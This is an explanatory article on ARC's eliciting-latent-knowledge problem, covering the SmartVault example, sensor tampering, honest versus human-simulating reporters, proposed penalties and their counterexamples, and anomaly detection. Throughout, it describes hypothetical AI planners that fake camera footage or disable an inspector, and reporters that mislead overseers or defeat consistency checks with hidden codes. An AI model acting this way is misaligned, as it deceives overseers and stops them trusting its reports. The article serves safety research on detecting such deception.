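# Eliciting latent knowledge from agents that plan with a learned world model

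## The planner, its world model and the reporter

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world when its overseers cannot check the answer. The knowledge is latent because the system relies on it to do its job but never outputs it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). ARC works on the theory of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

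ARC posed the problem for an agent with a learned world model, which predicts what will follow from the agent's actions. The agent chooses actions by searching for the ones whose predicted results look best, and its world model has finished learning by the time anyone asks the agent a question. A language model that answers in text does not obviously search over actions with a world model. A general AI built on the principles of the human brain would do so, but it would never stop learning. How far the problem and its proposed solutions apply to such machines depends on which parts of ARC's agent they share.

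### The SmartVault

The agent in the example runs an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators with one job, which is to stop anyone from stealing a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI works them. Each decision goes through four steps:

1. The world model, which ARC calls the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and one candidate sequence of actions.
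2. It outputs a prediction of what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence.
3. A second learned model, which has learned to imitate human ratings of such footage, scores how good the prediction looks.
4. The planner, the part that searches over possible actions, repeats this for a great many sequences and executes the one with the best score.

Here, *before* is the footage so far, *action* is a candidate action sequence, and *after* is the later footage. The world model is a probability distribution p_θ(after | before, action), where θ stands for the parameters adjusted in training. The planner looks for the action whose predicted *after* scores highest. People can follow some simple action sequences but not most of the interesting ones, so they judge the predicted footage rather than the plan itself.

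Christiano and colleagues make two simplifications. The AI controlling their vault chooses a whole sequence of actions at once, but a realistic one would act, observe the result and plan again. Their AI also searches by brute force, whereas a realistic one would use other learned models to decide which plans to consider, and those models might have latent knowledge of their own. Christiano and colleagues don't think either complication changes the basic picture.

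Engineers build planners of this general shape. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes one mathematically. An encoder turns the current camera image o_t into a latent state z_t, a list of internal variables in which the network represents the situation. A prediction map takes a latent state and an action and gives the next latent state, so applying it N times produces an imagined future N steps long. A cost function then compares the last imagined state with an encoding of the goal, and the planner adjusts its candidate plan to reduce the cost. The most important difference from the SmartVault is that plans are scored by comparing latent states, so nobody looks at predicted footage. But the agent still observes the world through images, so misleading images remain a concern.

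Planners like this one are also much weaker than the SmartVault. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a visual world model, V-JEPA 2.1, on sixteen simulated robot tasks and found that it could guide planning only when the target lay close to the end of the imagined trajectory. Plans for targets beyond that point still failed when the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, replaced the world model. An elaborate deception of a security camera would presumably take many steps, so the SmartVault is best read as a more capable future machine with a similar design.

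### Why the search can select tampering

The planner's score depends on what the footage looks like, so the diamond affects the score only through the footage. Some of the sequences the planner considers may put a convincing fake on the pedestal, or feed the camera an old recording, and then let the diamond be taken. This is sensor tampering, which means making a camera or other sensor show something other than what is happening.

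The agent does not have to be hostile to choose a plan that fakes the footage. Suppose an honest defence of the vault produces good-looking footage only 95 times in 100, because a robber occasionally gets through in plain view, while a plan that begins by looping old footage produces it 999 times in 1,000. A planner that maximises the expected score will choose the second plan. A wider search is more likely to include a plan of this sort.

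The concern is older than ELK. Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), wrote the observation at time t as O(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t describes how the features that matter for the task relate to what the sensor shows. An agent tampers when it pushes that relationship outside its intended range. The definition refers to task-relevant features because an agent can tamper without altering the sensor itself. If it holds a photograph in front of a camera, the camera still shows exactly what is in front of it, and nothing about the sensor has changed in terms of the full physical state, but the link between the footage and the diamond has changed. Inspecting the camera for damage would therefore miss this kind of tampering.

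The vault's owner could add more sensors, set cameras to watch each other, or send a person in to look. Christiano and colleagues favour doing this but would not rely on it. Extra sensors may stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated planner, and people would find out only by experience whether they do. Christiano and colleagues also dislike the prospect of the owner continually buying cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They count a human inspector as one more sensor, and in the worst case they imagine, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

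Another option would be never to build agents that pick incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that if such agents turn out to be very effective, incentives will probably lead somebody to build them anyway.

### What the world model has to represent

The hope behind ELK is that the machine already contains the information its owner lacks. Suppose a plan starts looping old footage at minute two and lets a robber take the diamond at minute three. To predict the footage for minute four correctly, the world model must account for the feed now being a recording. Otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. Some internal variable must therefore differ between the cases with and without the loop.

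Christiano and colleagues make this concrete by supposing the world model is a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which and a probability rule for each variable. One variable is the action sequence, two others are the earlier and later footage, and the rest represent anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. To make a prediction, the model fixes the earlier footage and the action sequence, computes the joint probabilities of all the other variables, and reads off the later footage. If it predicts a diamond on screen *because* a robber will interfere with the camera, the interference must be represented somewhere in those joint probabilities.

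*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that no real network is a single tidy Bayes net. It argues that a network might well reason this way about some things some of the time, and that if a method fails in the tidy case, there is little reason to expect it to work in a messier one. It also suggests that messiness would, if anything, make the problem harder.

The argument shows that the information is present, but not that it is in a form a person could find. It also applies only where the footage depends on the tampering. If nearly every clip in the training data ends with a diamond on a pedestal, then "diamond on a pedestal" is a fair guess for almost any plan, and a world model that relies on this guess could predict the footage correctly without representing the robber. ARC's conditions for saying that a model knows something, described below, cover this case.

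### Adding a reporter

The reporter is a trained component that reads the world model's latent state and answers questions about the world. The people judging the footage could ask it whether the footage shows what is really happening and reject any plan that gets the answer "no", even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked. In the simplest design, the reporter is a second output branch on the same network, so it shares the computation the world model uses to infer what is happening.

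To write its training down, Christiano and colleagues treat the world model as a variational autoencoder, a standard kind of network that explains data through hidden variables. The latent state is a vector of numbers, z, and the parameters θ define three distributions:

- the prediction, p_θ(z | before, action), which says what the model expects to happen;
- the posterior, q_θ(z | before, action, after), which says what the model thinks did happen once it has the later footage;
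- the observation model, p_θ(after | z), which turns a latent state back into footage.

Training lowers a loss with two terms. For one clip, in the textbook form,

loss(θ) = KL( q_θ(z | before, action, after) ‖ p_θ(z | before, action) ) − log p_θ(after | z), with z drawn from q_θ.

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's prediction of the latent state was from the posterior computed once the footage is available. The second is large when the latent state makes the actual footage improbable. (ARC's pseudocode decodes a latent state drawn from the prediction instead of the posterior, so the loss is not quite the standard bound ARC names, but this does not affect the reporter.) Training requires only footage, not human judgement, so the world model can learn from plans that no person understands.

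The reporter is a function R(question, z) with parameters of its own, and its training does need people. A person looks at a clip, with its before, action and after, and asks a question that he or she thinks has a clear answer. The posterior supplies a latent state for the same clip. The reporter computes an answer from the question and that latent state, and the person's judgement sets the loss:

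reporter loss = ℓ( before, action, after, question, R(question, z) ), with z drawn from q_θ(z | before, action, after).

Here ℓ is never negative and is zero for a good answer. The person sees the footage but not z. The reporter gets z instead of the footage, but z must encode the footage because the observation model has to rebuild it from z. When the planner is evaluating a plan, the later footage does not exist yet, so z has to come from the prediction, and the reporter answers about the future that z describes.

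People must be able to judge the training clips. One way to get such clips is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that a person watching can easily see whatever it does, including any clumsy attempt to tamper with the camera. The reporter then has to generalise from these cases to the plans of a strong planner. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) makes the same distinction in experiments with four text datasets for language models. It uses a trusted set of examples, where the overseers understand the actions and their effects well enough to rule out tampering, and a wider, untrusted set, where tampering sometimes happens and the overseers don't know when.

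There is a decent case for expecting the reporter to generalise well. The world model already represents what is going on, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that representation into words. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but they object that another reporter would do equally well in training.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

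Suppose the person judging the clips also thinks with a Bayes net, one whose variables are human concepts. One variable is the diamond's location, and its possible values include "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The world model may have no variable for the diamond's location, and may instead have one for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The person and the world model would then represent the same diamond using different ontologies, or sets of concepts for describing the world.

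A short procedure translates the world model's points into the human's categories. It searches the points for the one with the diamond, checks which human category that point falls under, and sets the human variable to that category. If the coordinates are far away, the variable becomes "out of the country". Christiano and colleagues use the term "direct translator" for a reporter that does this for every concept a question needs and then answers as a person with those beliefs would. Its answers are based on what the world model represents as true.

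The human simulator takes only the earlier footage, the action sequence and the predicted later footage from the latent state. It fills in the human variables with what a person would conclude from seeing these, and reports that. The direct translator instead fills in the human variables with what the person ought to believe, given everything the world model represents.

For the question "Is the diamond in the room?" the two compare as follows.

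| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trapdoor catches the robber | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber carries the diamond out in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake and loops the camera feed during the swap | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

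The training set consists of clips like those in the first two rows. In each clip, the person is right about what happened, and we assume the world model is too. The direct translator gives the true answer because the world model contains it. The human simulator gives the person's answer, which is also true. Since the two reporters give the same answer on every clip, they have the same total loss, and training to lower that loss does not favour either one.

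Adding clips like the third row makes matters worse if the same people label them. The label would be "yes", so the human simulator would get a loss of zero and the direct translator would be penalised for being right. Labels that record what an observer concludes from the footage either produce a tie or favour the human simulator. They also favour the human simulator when the world model is wrong about a clip that the person reads correctly. Breaking the tie requires either labels from a better-informed source or a regulariser, which is a penalty added to the loss to prefer one kind of solution among those that fit the data equally well.

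If training produces the human simulator, the reporter is useless for its purpose. Its answers are based on the footage and actions that the evaluators already had, so a plan that fools them also makes the reporter answer wrongly, and the planner again gains from tampering.

Many other bad reporters also fit the training clips. One answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues set these aside because ordinary regularisation would probably eliminate them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it is a sensible procedure and, in one respect, the correct account of the data, since human judgement produced the labels.

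Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters step by step, would find the human simulator. They look for training methods that work however the world model works internally, so one plausible failure is enough for them to reject a method. Someone who cares about what usually happens could accept the whole argument and still expect the simple approach to work most of the time. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about how much risk to accept from a machine that nobody can check.

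*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the two terms beyond the vault example, to language models. There, the human simulator is a model that reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

### When a model counts as knowing something

Christiano and colleagues define a successful solution as one that adds a question-answering ability to a trained model. The new model runs about as fast as the old one and does about as well at the original task, and when asked a question, it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. This definition depends on the word "knows", for which they give informal conditions but no formal definition. If a model gives the wrong answer while all of the conditions hold, they count that as strong evidence that it knew of a better answer.

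Take the swapped diamond again, with a reporter that says "the diamond is in the room". The conditions come out like this:

- The question is plainly about something in the outside world, here the whereabouts of the diamond, and it meant the same thing in the training examples.
- The right answer and the given answer are very different, as "in the room" and "gone" are.
- The diamond's whereabouts have observable effects, and people roughly understand those effects.
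- The model understands how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about diamonds and rooms in hypothetical cases, and it answers correctly where people can work the answer out and where doing so lowers its loss.
- The whereabouts matter for the model's own task, in that the best prediction would have been different had the diamond been elsewhere.
- Some feature of the model's computation tracks the whereabouts reliably, and that tracking is part of what causes the model to predict well.
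- In this particular case, the same feature makes the model's prediction fit the real world much better than it would fit a world in which the given answer was the better one.

The last two conditions matter most. They exclude a world model that predicts a diamond on a pedestal by default, because no feature tracking the diamond is responsible for that model's success. They are also the hardest to establish, since they are causal claims about the inside of a network, and Christiano and colleagues say they don't know how to test them in an arbitrary case. They don't consider this urgent, because every method they had examined failed in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew. They would consider it progress to find a method that failed only in debatable cases.

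That attitude makes sense for inventing counterexamples on paper, but it helps less when someone has to measure the two causal conditions in a trained network to find out whether its reporter is honest.

### Plain questions only

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to what they call narrow elicitation. The reporter has to answer correctly only when the question already means something to the person asking and the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. It does not have to teach anyone new concepts or rule on borderline cases.

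The reporter is mainly meant to identify why things look normal. If the data show a happy person, the person may be fine. But the data may also no longer come from the camera, the camera may be facing a moving picture, or an actor may have taken the person's place. The reporter has to distinguish the first case from the others. It need not explain how the others work, and for a cause beyond human understanding, "it happened by chance" would be an acceptable answer.

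In one of their examples, an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and a person asks it whether this is the chair he was sitting on a minute ago. The AI has no variable for the chair, but it should say yes, because an ordinary chair persisting in the ordinary way explains why the scene looks the same. If someone had secretly replaced the chair with a lookalike, the AI would be clearly wrong to say that nothing had happened to the chair.

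Or suppose that tiny machines in Bob's brain influence what he says. If Bob is asked for a random number and says "7", the reporter may attribute this to randomness, since people have no better explanation of such choices. But suppose Bob is asked for the capital of France and says "Paris", and the machines computed the answer after hollowing out the part of his brain that used to produce it. The reporter would be wrong to say that Bob learned the answer in school, because people do have an explanation of how Bob answers that question, and it is false here.

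Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for deploying powerful AI safely, because people who can tell whether they are really safe and well can leave harder questions about what they want to their later, wiser selves. They acknowledge that an advertisement designed with superhuman skill could shift someone's values over five years without any single event they would recognise as wrong, so a narrow reporter would have nothing to report. They sketch a separate defence, which compares many possible futures that look equally good to the person, but say it needs much more work.

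### The older problem, and a world model that keeps changing

ARC described the report's core difficulty, when announcing it, as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers had already worked on this problem as ontology identification, the task of finding which parts of a model's ontology correspond to given human concepts. Christiano and colleagues give much of the credit to people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group. The first write-up they know of is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which concerns agents that replace the ontology used to define their goals. The report's diamond also has a precedent in *ontology identification*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong that explains the problem through a hypothetical program whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible.

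The tutorial defines the problem as loading a goal into an advanced agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in ways its developers did not foresee. The ELK version leaves out this change over time. Christiano and colleagues ask how to read a world model that gradient descent has trained, whereas earlier authors asked what happens to a goal as the agent keeps learning. They regard this as mostly a difference of framing.

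For some agents it may be more than that. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, uses that term for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and reasons by principles similar to those of the human brain. In *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* he argues that the brain runs a yet-to-be-invented variant of model-based reinforcement learning, the family of methods in which an agent uses a world model to pursue reward. A brain-like AGI would then have a planner and a world model, like the SmartVault. But Byrnes also expects it to keep learning as it runs. Below, deployment learning means changes to the world model's parameters that continue while the agent is in use. The reporter's loss treats θ as fixed, but under deployment learning θ keeps changing after the reporter's training has ended, which also changes the latent state z that the reporter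 learned to read.

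## Training methods for a reporter when the world model is fixed

With the parameters θ fixed, training a truthful reporter requires a method that favors the direct translator over the human simulator when both do equally well in training. Christiano and colleagues search for such a method through a game. A "builder" proposes a training method. A "breaker" responds with a case that describes how the world model and the human might each reason, and with a bad reporter that the method would produce in that case. The builder may object that the case is incoherent. If the objection fails, the method is rejected.

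The game is quick because people can reject many methods on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. Some of the breaker's cases depend on a limit on the resources used to train the reporter. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to add only a little to the resources needed to train the world model, so that nobody gains much by leaving it out.

### Better labels

Labels from someone who knows more than the person watching the footage would distinguish the two reporters. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. A trusted operator, whose job is to fool the observers, thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the feed is genuine. If the operator labels this example, a reporter that simulates the observer will get it wrong.

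A reporter that simulates a more patient observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities would match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants can be both honest and capable. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process that ends with a person understanding it. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. With the compute available, the assistants may therefore be unable to teach people everything the world model has learned.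 A reporter that simulates the best-informed human they can produce will then pass every training example.

Imitative generalization tries to avoid this problem by applying gradient descent to the human's own model of the world. It searches for the change to this model that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions, and it penalises changes that people find improbable. People then adopt the improved model and use it to label clips. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to say where the diamond is, so the original problem would remain. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people with enough time would recognise the right correspondence, but they cannot say how people would do this for an arbitrary model.

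### What a penalty has to achieve

The other approach is to add a regulariser:

total loss = reporter loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since the two reporters tie on correctly labelled clips, training prefers whichever has the smaller penalty.

Real labels contain mistakes, and the human simulator copies them. A penalty that favours the direct translator makes some mistakes tolerable. For example, if 10,000 clips are enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be tolerable. To keep errors rare, Christiano and colleagues suggest applying a loss only to answers that a person is confident are wrong, and using an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken so that people can discard doubtful clips. They consider errors in the data easier to deal with than the choice between two reporters that fit perfect data equally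 well.

### Complexity, and the Game of Life

A human simulator has to contain a complete model of how people think the world works. A direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the world model's variables, and very few definitions if it answers a single question. So a penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squared weights, should favour the direct translator.

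The counterexample is a very large world model. The human's model stays the same size as the world model grows, but the definitions may grow without any obvious limit.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In their example, the grid is the whole universe, and its inhabitants can't see individual cells, only how many are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000.

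The world model has learned the three rules. Its latent state is a probability distribution over the complete histories of the grid that are consistent with the observed counts. The inhabitants instead think in terms of objects. An object of type D adds five to the count and moves diagonally, and one of type E adds thirteen and moves in a straight line at twice the speed. They call anything confusing "active" or "stable".

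Someone now asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time.

- The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up a D, checks each history for that pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it.
- The human simulator works out which counts the inhabitants would see in each history, infers what they would believe after seeing those counts, and reports that.

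If the objects were much bigger, the direct translator would still have to store the full pattern for every type of object, so its length would grow in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only how objects behave, and a rule like "moves diagonally at speed 1" has the same length whether the pattern has five cells or five million. For example, suppose the inhabitants' whole theory takes 10,000 bits to write down and covers five types of object. Once the average pattern takes more than 2,000 bits, the five patterns together take more than 10,000, so the direct translator is the longer program and a penalty on complexity selects the human simulator.

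The example depends on the assumption that the inhabitants' theory grows more slowly than the patterns do. That seems reasonable for objects with intricate insides and simple behaviour, but it would fail for big patterns with a short description, such as a repeating tile.

### Computation time

A penalty on the reporter's running time might succeed where a penalty on its length fails, because the direct translator can reuse inferences the world model has already made. It only has to look up the answer, while the human simulator has to go through a person's whole chain of inference to answer even one simple question.

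The size of the world model is a problem here too, because a large enough one makes the human simulator the faster reporter. The time human inference takes does not depend on the size of the world model, but looking up an answer among 10¹³ variables may require reading many of them. In the Game of Life, checking for a pattern takes time proportional to the number of cells.

That argument needs human inference to be fairly easy, and some inference problems are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. Such problems would help only if the training clips included questions that are hard to answer from the footage but that the world model has solved, and both reporters would probably fail on encrypted text. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever dataset with this property, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier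 ones.

### Reading "downstream" variables

The world model computes the predicted footage last, and must have computed the diamond's location before that. A reporter that needs the footage to say whether the diamond is in the room is therefore suspicious. This suggests letting the reporter choose which internal variables to read, then penalizing it for all the computation used to produce them as well as its own. In the variational autoencoder, this takes only a small change, which is to give the reporter the random noise that determines z, instead of z itself, so that it has to recompute whatever it needs.

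Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Much later, the screen rips. The direct translator can stop computing at the theft, but the human simulator has to continue to the end of the clip to find out whether the viewer will see the rip.

In the counterexample, a very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that no viewer could ever notice, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera has been tampered with, it is certain that the viewer will think the diamond is safe, but the robber may still leave the diamond alone or take it. A reporter could stop as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will believe so. It would then answer "safe" before the direct translator finishes. If this shortcut ever saves computation on a training clip, the penalty favours it.

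This failure is milder than the others, because such a reporter may still have to know how to translate directly, with harmful shortcuts added. Christiano and colleagues hope to use imitative generalization to have people learn the translator and the shortcuts separately, then discard the shortcuts. They call this plausible but put its probability below 50%.

### Working with many different world models

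A direct translator is specific to one world model. For example, it might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, and almost any change to the world model would make that test meaningless. The human simulator uses only the footage, so it works with every world model that represents footage in the same way.

The proposed penalty is the logarithm of the number of world models that a reporter works with. Roughly, a reporter works with a world model if its answers look plausible to a person who sees them next to the predicted footage. Christiano and colleagues justify the penalty in terms of description length. If a reporter works with only sixteen world models, four more bits are enough to specify the real one, so the reporter already contains most of the information needed to describe it. A long reporter that works with few world models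 can therefore have a lower total description length than a short one that works with many. In practice, training would search for a simpler world model that is still consistent with the reporter, and penalize the reporter for how much more complex the real one is.

A bad reporter can meet this standard by memorising the world model. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the world model against its stored copy. If they differ, it gives nonsense, and otherwise it simulates the human. It works with exactly one world model, so its penalty is log 1 = 0. If the direct translator, the human simulator and the world model are T, H and W bits long, the memorising reporter is about H + W bits long, so it beats the direct translator whenever H + W < T. In the Game of Life, the laws that go into W are three short rules, while T grows with the size of the objects.

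A realistic W would be larger, because a world model also has to describe how things start out, including the people in the scene. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the method work, but they consider the question open. The memorising trick does seem to be at a large disadvantage when the reporter is much simpler than the world model, which they think is typical.

### Inconsistency across inputs

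A human simulator treats each clip separately, so comparing a reporter's answers across clips may show whether it is one. If two clips have nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other, a reporter that mentions tampering only where it is obvious is probably simulating a human.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical test. Let X be a feature of the vault's actions that looks innocent but is a first step towards corrupting the camera, such as repeated access to one location in memory. The world model captures this connection and assigns tampering a 49% probability when X is present. A person can notice X but doesn't see the connection, and assigns tampering a 1% probability. Both assign a 1% probability to a successful defence of the diamond, and both treat tampering and defence as independent. The diamond looks safe if either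 happens. Given X, the probability that the diamond looks safe is therefore about 50% under the world model and about 2% by the person's estimate.

The human simulator takes its footage from the world model and its interpretation from the person. In half of all cases with X, the footage shows a safe diamond. The person's probabilities in those cases are

P(tampering | looks safe, X) = 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 50%, and the same for a defence;

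P(both | looks safe, X) = (0.01 × 0.01) / 0.0199 ≈ 0.5%.

In the other half the diamond is visibly gone, so neither event has happened. Halving the figures above gives the human simulator's answers over all cases with X:

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Successful defence | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.3% |
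| Correlation between the two | 0 | −0.32 |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the human simulator's figure for both tampering and a defence, but their own rule gives 0.25%. With either figure, the two explanations are negatively correlated, because the person sees safe-looking diamonds far more often than expected and explains each one by tampering or by a defence, but hardly ever by both.

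The sign of the correlation is predictable in general. Let a and d be the person's probabilities for tampering and defence, L = a + d − ad the person's probability that the diamond looks safe, and q the world model's probability of the same thing, all given X. The human simulator's covariance between tampering and defence is

q·ad/L − (q·a/L)(q·d/L) = (q·ad/L)(1 − q/L).

This is negative when the world model assigns safe-looking diamonds a higher probability than the person does (q > L), positive when it assigns them a lower one, and zero when the two are equal. Overseers can estimate q and L by running the reporter on many inputs, so they can predict the sign of the correlation in a human simulator's answers and penalise correlation of that sign. A real vault might have the resources for only one of the two actions, in which case an honest reporter's answers would also be negatively correlated,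 but less strongly than a human simulator's.

A bad reporter can correct for the test. It starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for combinations like X, tampering and defence, and shifts its answers until the correlation disappears. To shift them in the right direction, it has to identify where the person's expectations are wrong. It could do this without running the enormous world model many times, because a model only slightly better than the person's would reveal many of the same errors. If the person's model has size N and the world model has size 10¹²N, running a model of size 2N takes almost no compute by comparison. Such a reporter could even score better than the direct translator by pushing its correlations past zero in the direction the test rewards. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check may still give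 the direct translator a large advantage.

### Many reporters and one alarm

If someone had to use a powerful AI with little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would recommend training many different reporters and rejecting a plan if *any* of them reports tampering. The reporters should differ in their penalties, architectures, optimisation methods and training data. The training data should include a small amount of extremely careful labelling, and some of the data should be hidden from the world model so that it cannot predict with certainty what the human evaluators can detect.

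The rule gives more weight to alarms because a reporter that does well on the training clips but fails on a sophisticated plan has most likely failed by reporting what a person would believe, which is that all is well. An alarm from one reporter is therefore informative even if the other nineteen report no problem. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms, or for disagreeing with each other for the sake of diversity.

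One weakness of an ensemble is false alarms. If twenty reporters each flag 1% of harmless plans, independently of one another, the planner loses about 18% of its harmless plans. A more serious weakness is that an ensemble made up entirely of human simulators raises no alarm in exactly the cases where one is needed. At least one of the penalties therefore has to work, though the designers don't need to know which one.

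### What the 2022 prize added

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals from the public in January and February 2022. It received 197, gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and paid out $274,000 including honourable mentions (*ELK prize results*, 2022). A proposal earned a prize if ARC judged that it dealt with every counterexample listed so far. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC had a counterexample for each of the main families of approaches.

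Several proposals rewarded reporters whose answers can change even when the footage stays the same, as the direct translator's do. A human simulator can satisfy this by using the latent state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. Other proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the world model's internal activations. Random stories don't help much with that, but a reporter could hide a code in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Stripping out the wording and demanding consistency makes this harder, but when a person is unsure whether tampering occurred, the reporter can still choose its answer to carry the code.

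Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world changes gradually. For example, in a series of robberies, the fake screen might go up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If a world model stores information as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the latent state but greatly changes the world it describes.

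Abram Demski's proposal uses the reporter to run experiments on the world model. A person asks what would follow if the answer to some question were different. The method makes the smallest change to the latent state that gets the reporter to give the new answer, then reruns the later computation. The person judges whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. A bad reporter can defeat this by checking one fixed part of the computation. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If that part has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical and answers as a human would if told about it.

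Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed versions of a method that uses a series of world models, each slightly more powerful than the last. Direct translation may be the simplest way to read the weakest model. Training then penalises only the difference between one reporter and the next, in the hope that updating an honest reporter always requires a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common optimistic view among machine learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because doing so requires only small updates. Its counterexample is a world model that acquires a second way of predicting, which might at first contribute only a small part of each prediction. For example, a model of individual cells in the Game of Life might begin to average in predictions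 from a model of gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. An honest reporter would still need a complete second translation for the new mode, and adding a human simulator for that mode alone may be simpler. The likely result is a reporter that is honest about some of what the world model knows and simulates a human about the rest.

One submitted idea resembles the ensemble but selects reporters that agree with each other instead of heeding an alarm from any one of them. If the penalties favour human simulators, most of the reporters will be human simulators of the same kind and will agree. Selecting for agreement would then discard a lone direct translator, which would be valuable if any alarm were heeded.

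### From honest answers to normal reasons

By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had shifted almost all of its effort to an idea that the 2021 report had listed as its most promising but called vague. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) replaces the question of what the reporter says with the question of whether the diamond appears on camera for the *normal reason*. ARC intends the approach for planners like the SmartVault's as well as for learned policies. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* presents the approach as a way to tell actions whose predicted outcomes are good from actions whose predicted outcomes only look good.

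The method starts with training clips that contain little or no tampering. For these clips, the world model predicts a very specific pattern: millions of pixels that form a diamond, consistent from every angle and steady over time. Something about the network's weights must explain this prediction. In a world model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the footage is just as steady, but the explanation no longer holds because the atoms were disturbed. The method doesn't require anyone to translate the world model into human concepts.

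In the simplest version, N separate reasons can make the diamond look safe, with probabilities p₁ to p_N in the training data. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the overseers know that the bad ones account for less than a small fraction ε of the total. They call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε. The detector flags a new plan if some plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond looks safe under that plan.

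Suppose that, among training clips where the diamond looks safe, nobody tried to steal it in 90%, the vault stopped a thief in 9.9%, and tampering hid a theft in 0.1%. With ε at 1%, a plausibly good set can leave out only the tampering, so the detector flags tampering and accepts defences. If thieves were rarer, with successful defences at 0.5% and no attempted theft in 99.4%, a plausibly good set could leave out defences too, and the detector would flag every successful defence. The Alignment Research Center accepts that a detector of this kind may flag a creative new defence just as it flags tampering.

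Its suggested remedy uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate both read normally because the diamond is safe. Tampering also makes both read normally, but not because the diamond is safe. The amended detector therefore looks for an explanation of why the two sensors *agree*. The explanation must still cover nearly all of the agreement in the training data and account for each sensor separately under the new plan, but otherwise it covers as little of the new agreement as possible. After a defence, it has to cover the new agreement, because "the diamond is safe" already links the sensors in the training data. After tampering, it can explain each false reading separately and leave their agreement unexplained, which raises the flag. ARC set the remedy aside until it had a working definition of an explanation.

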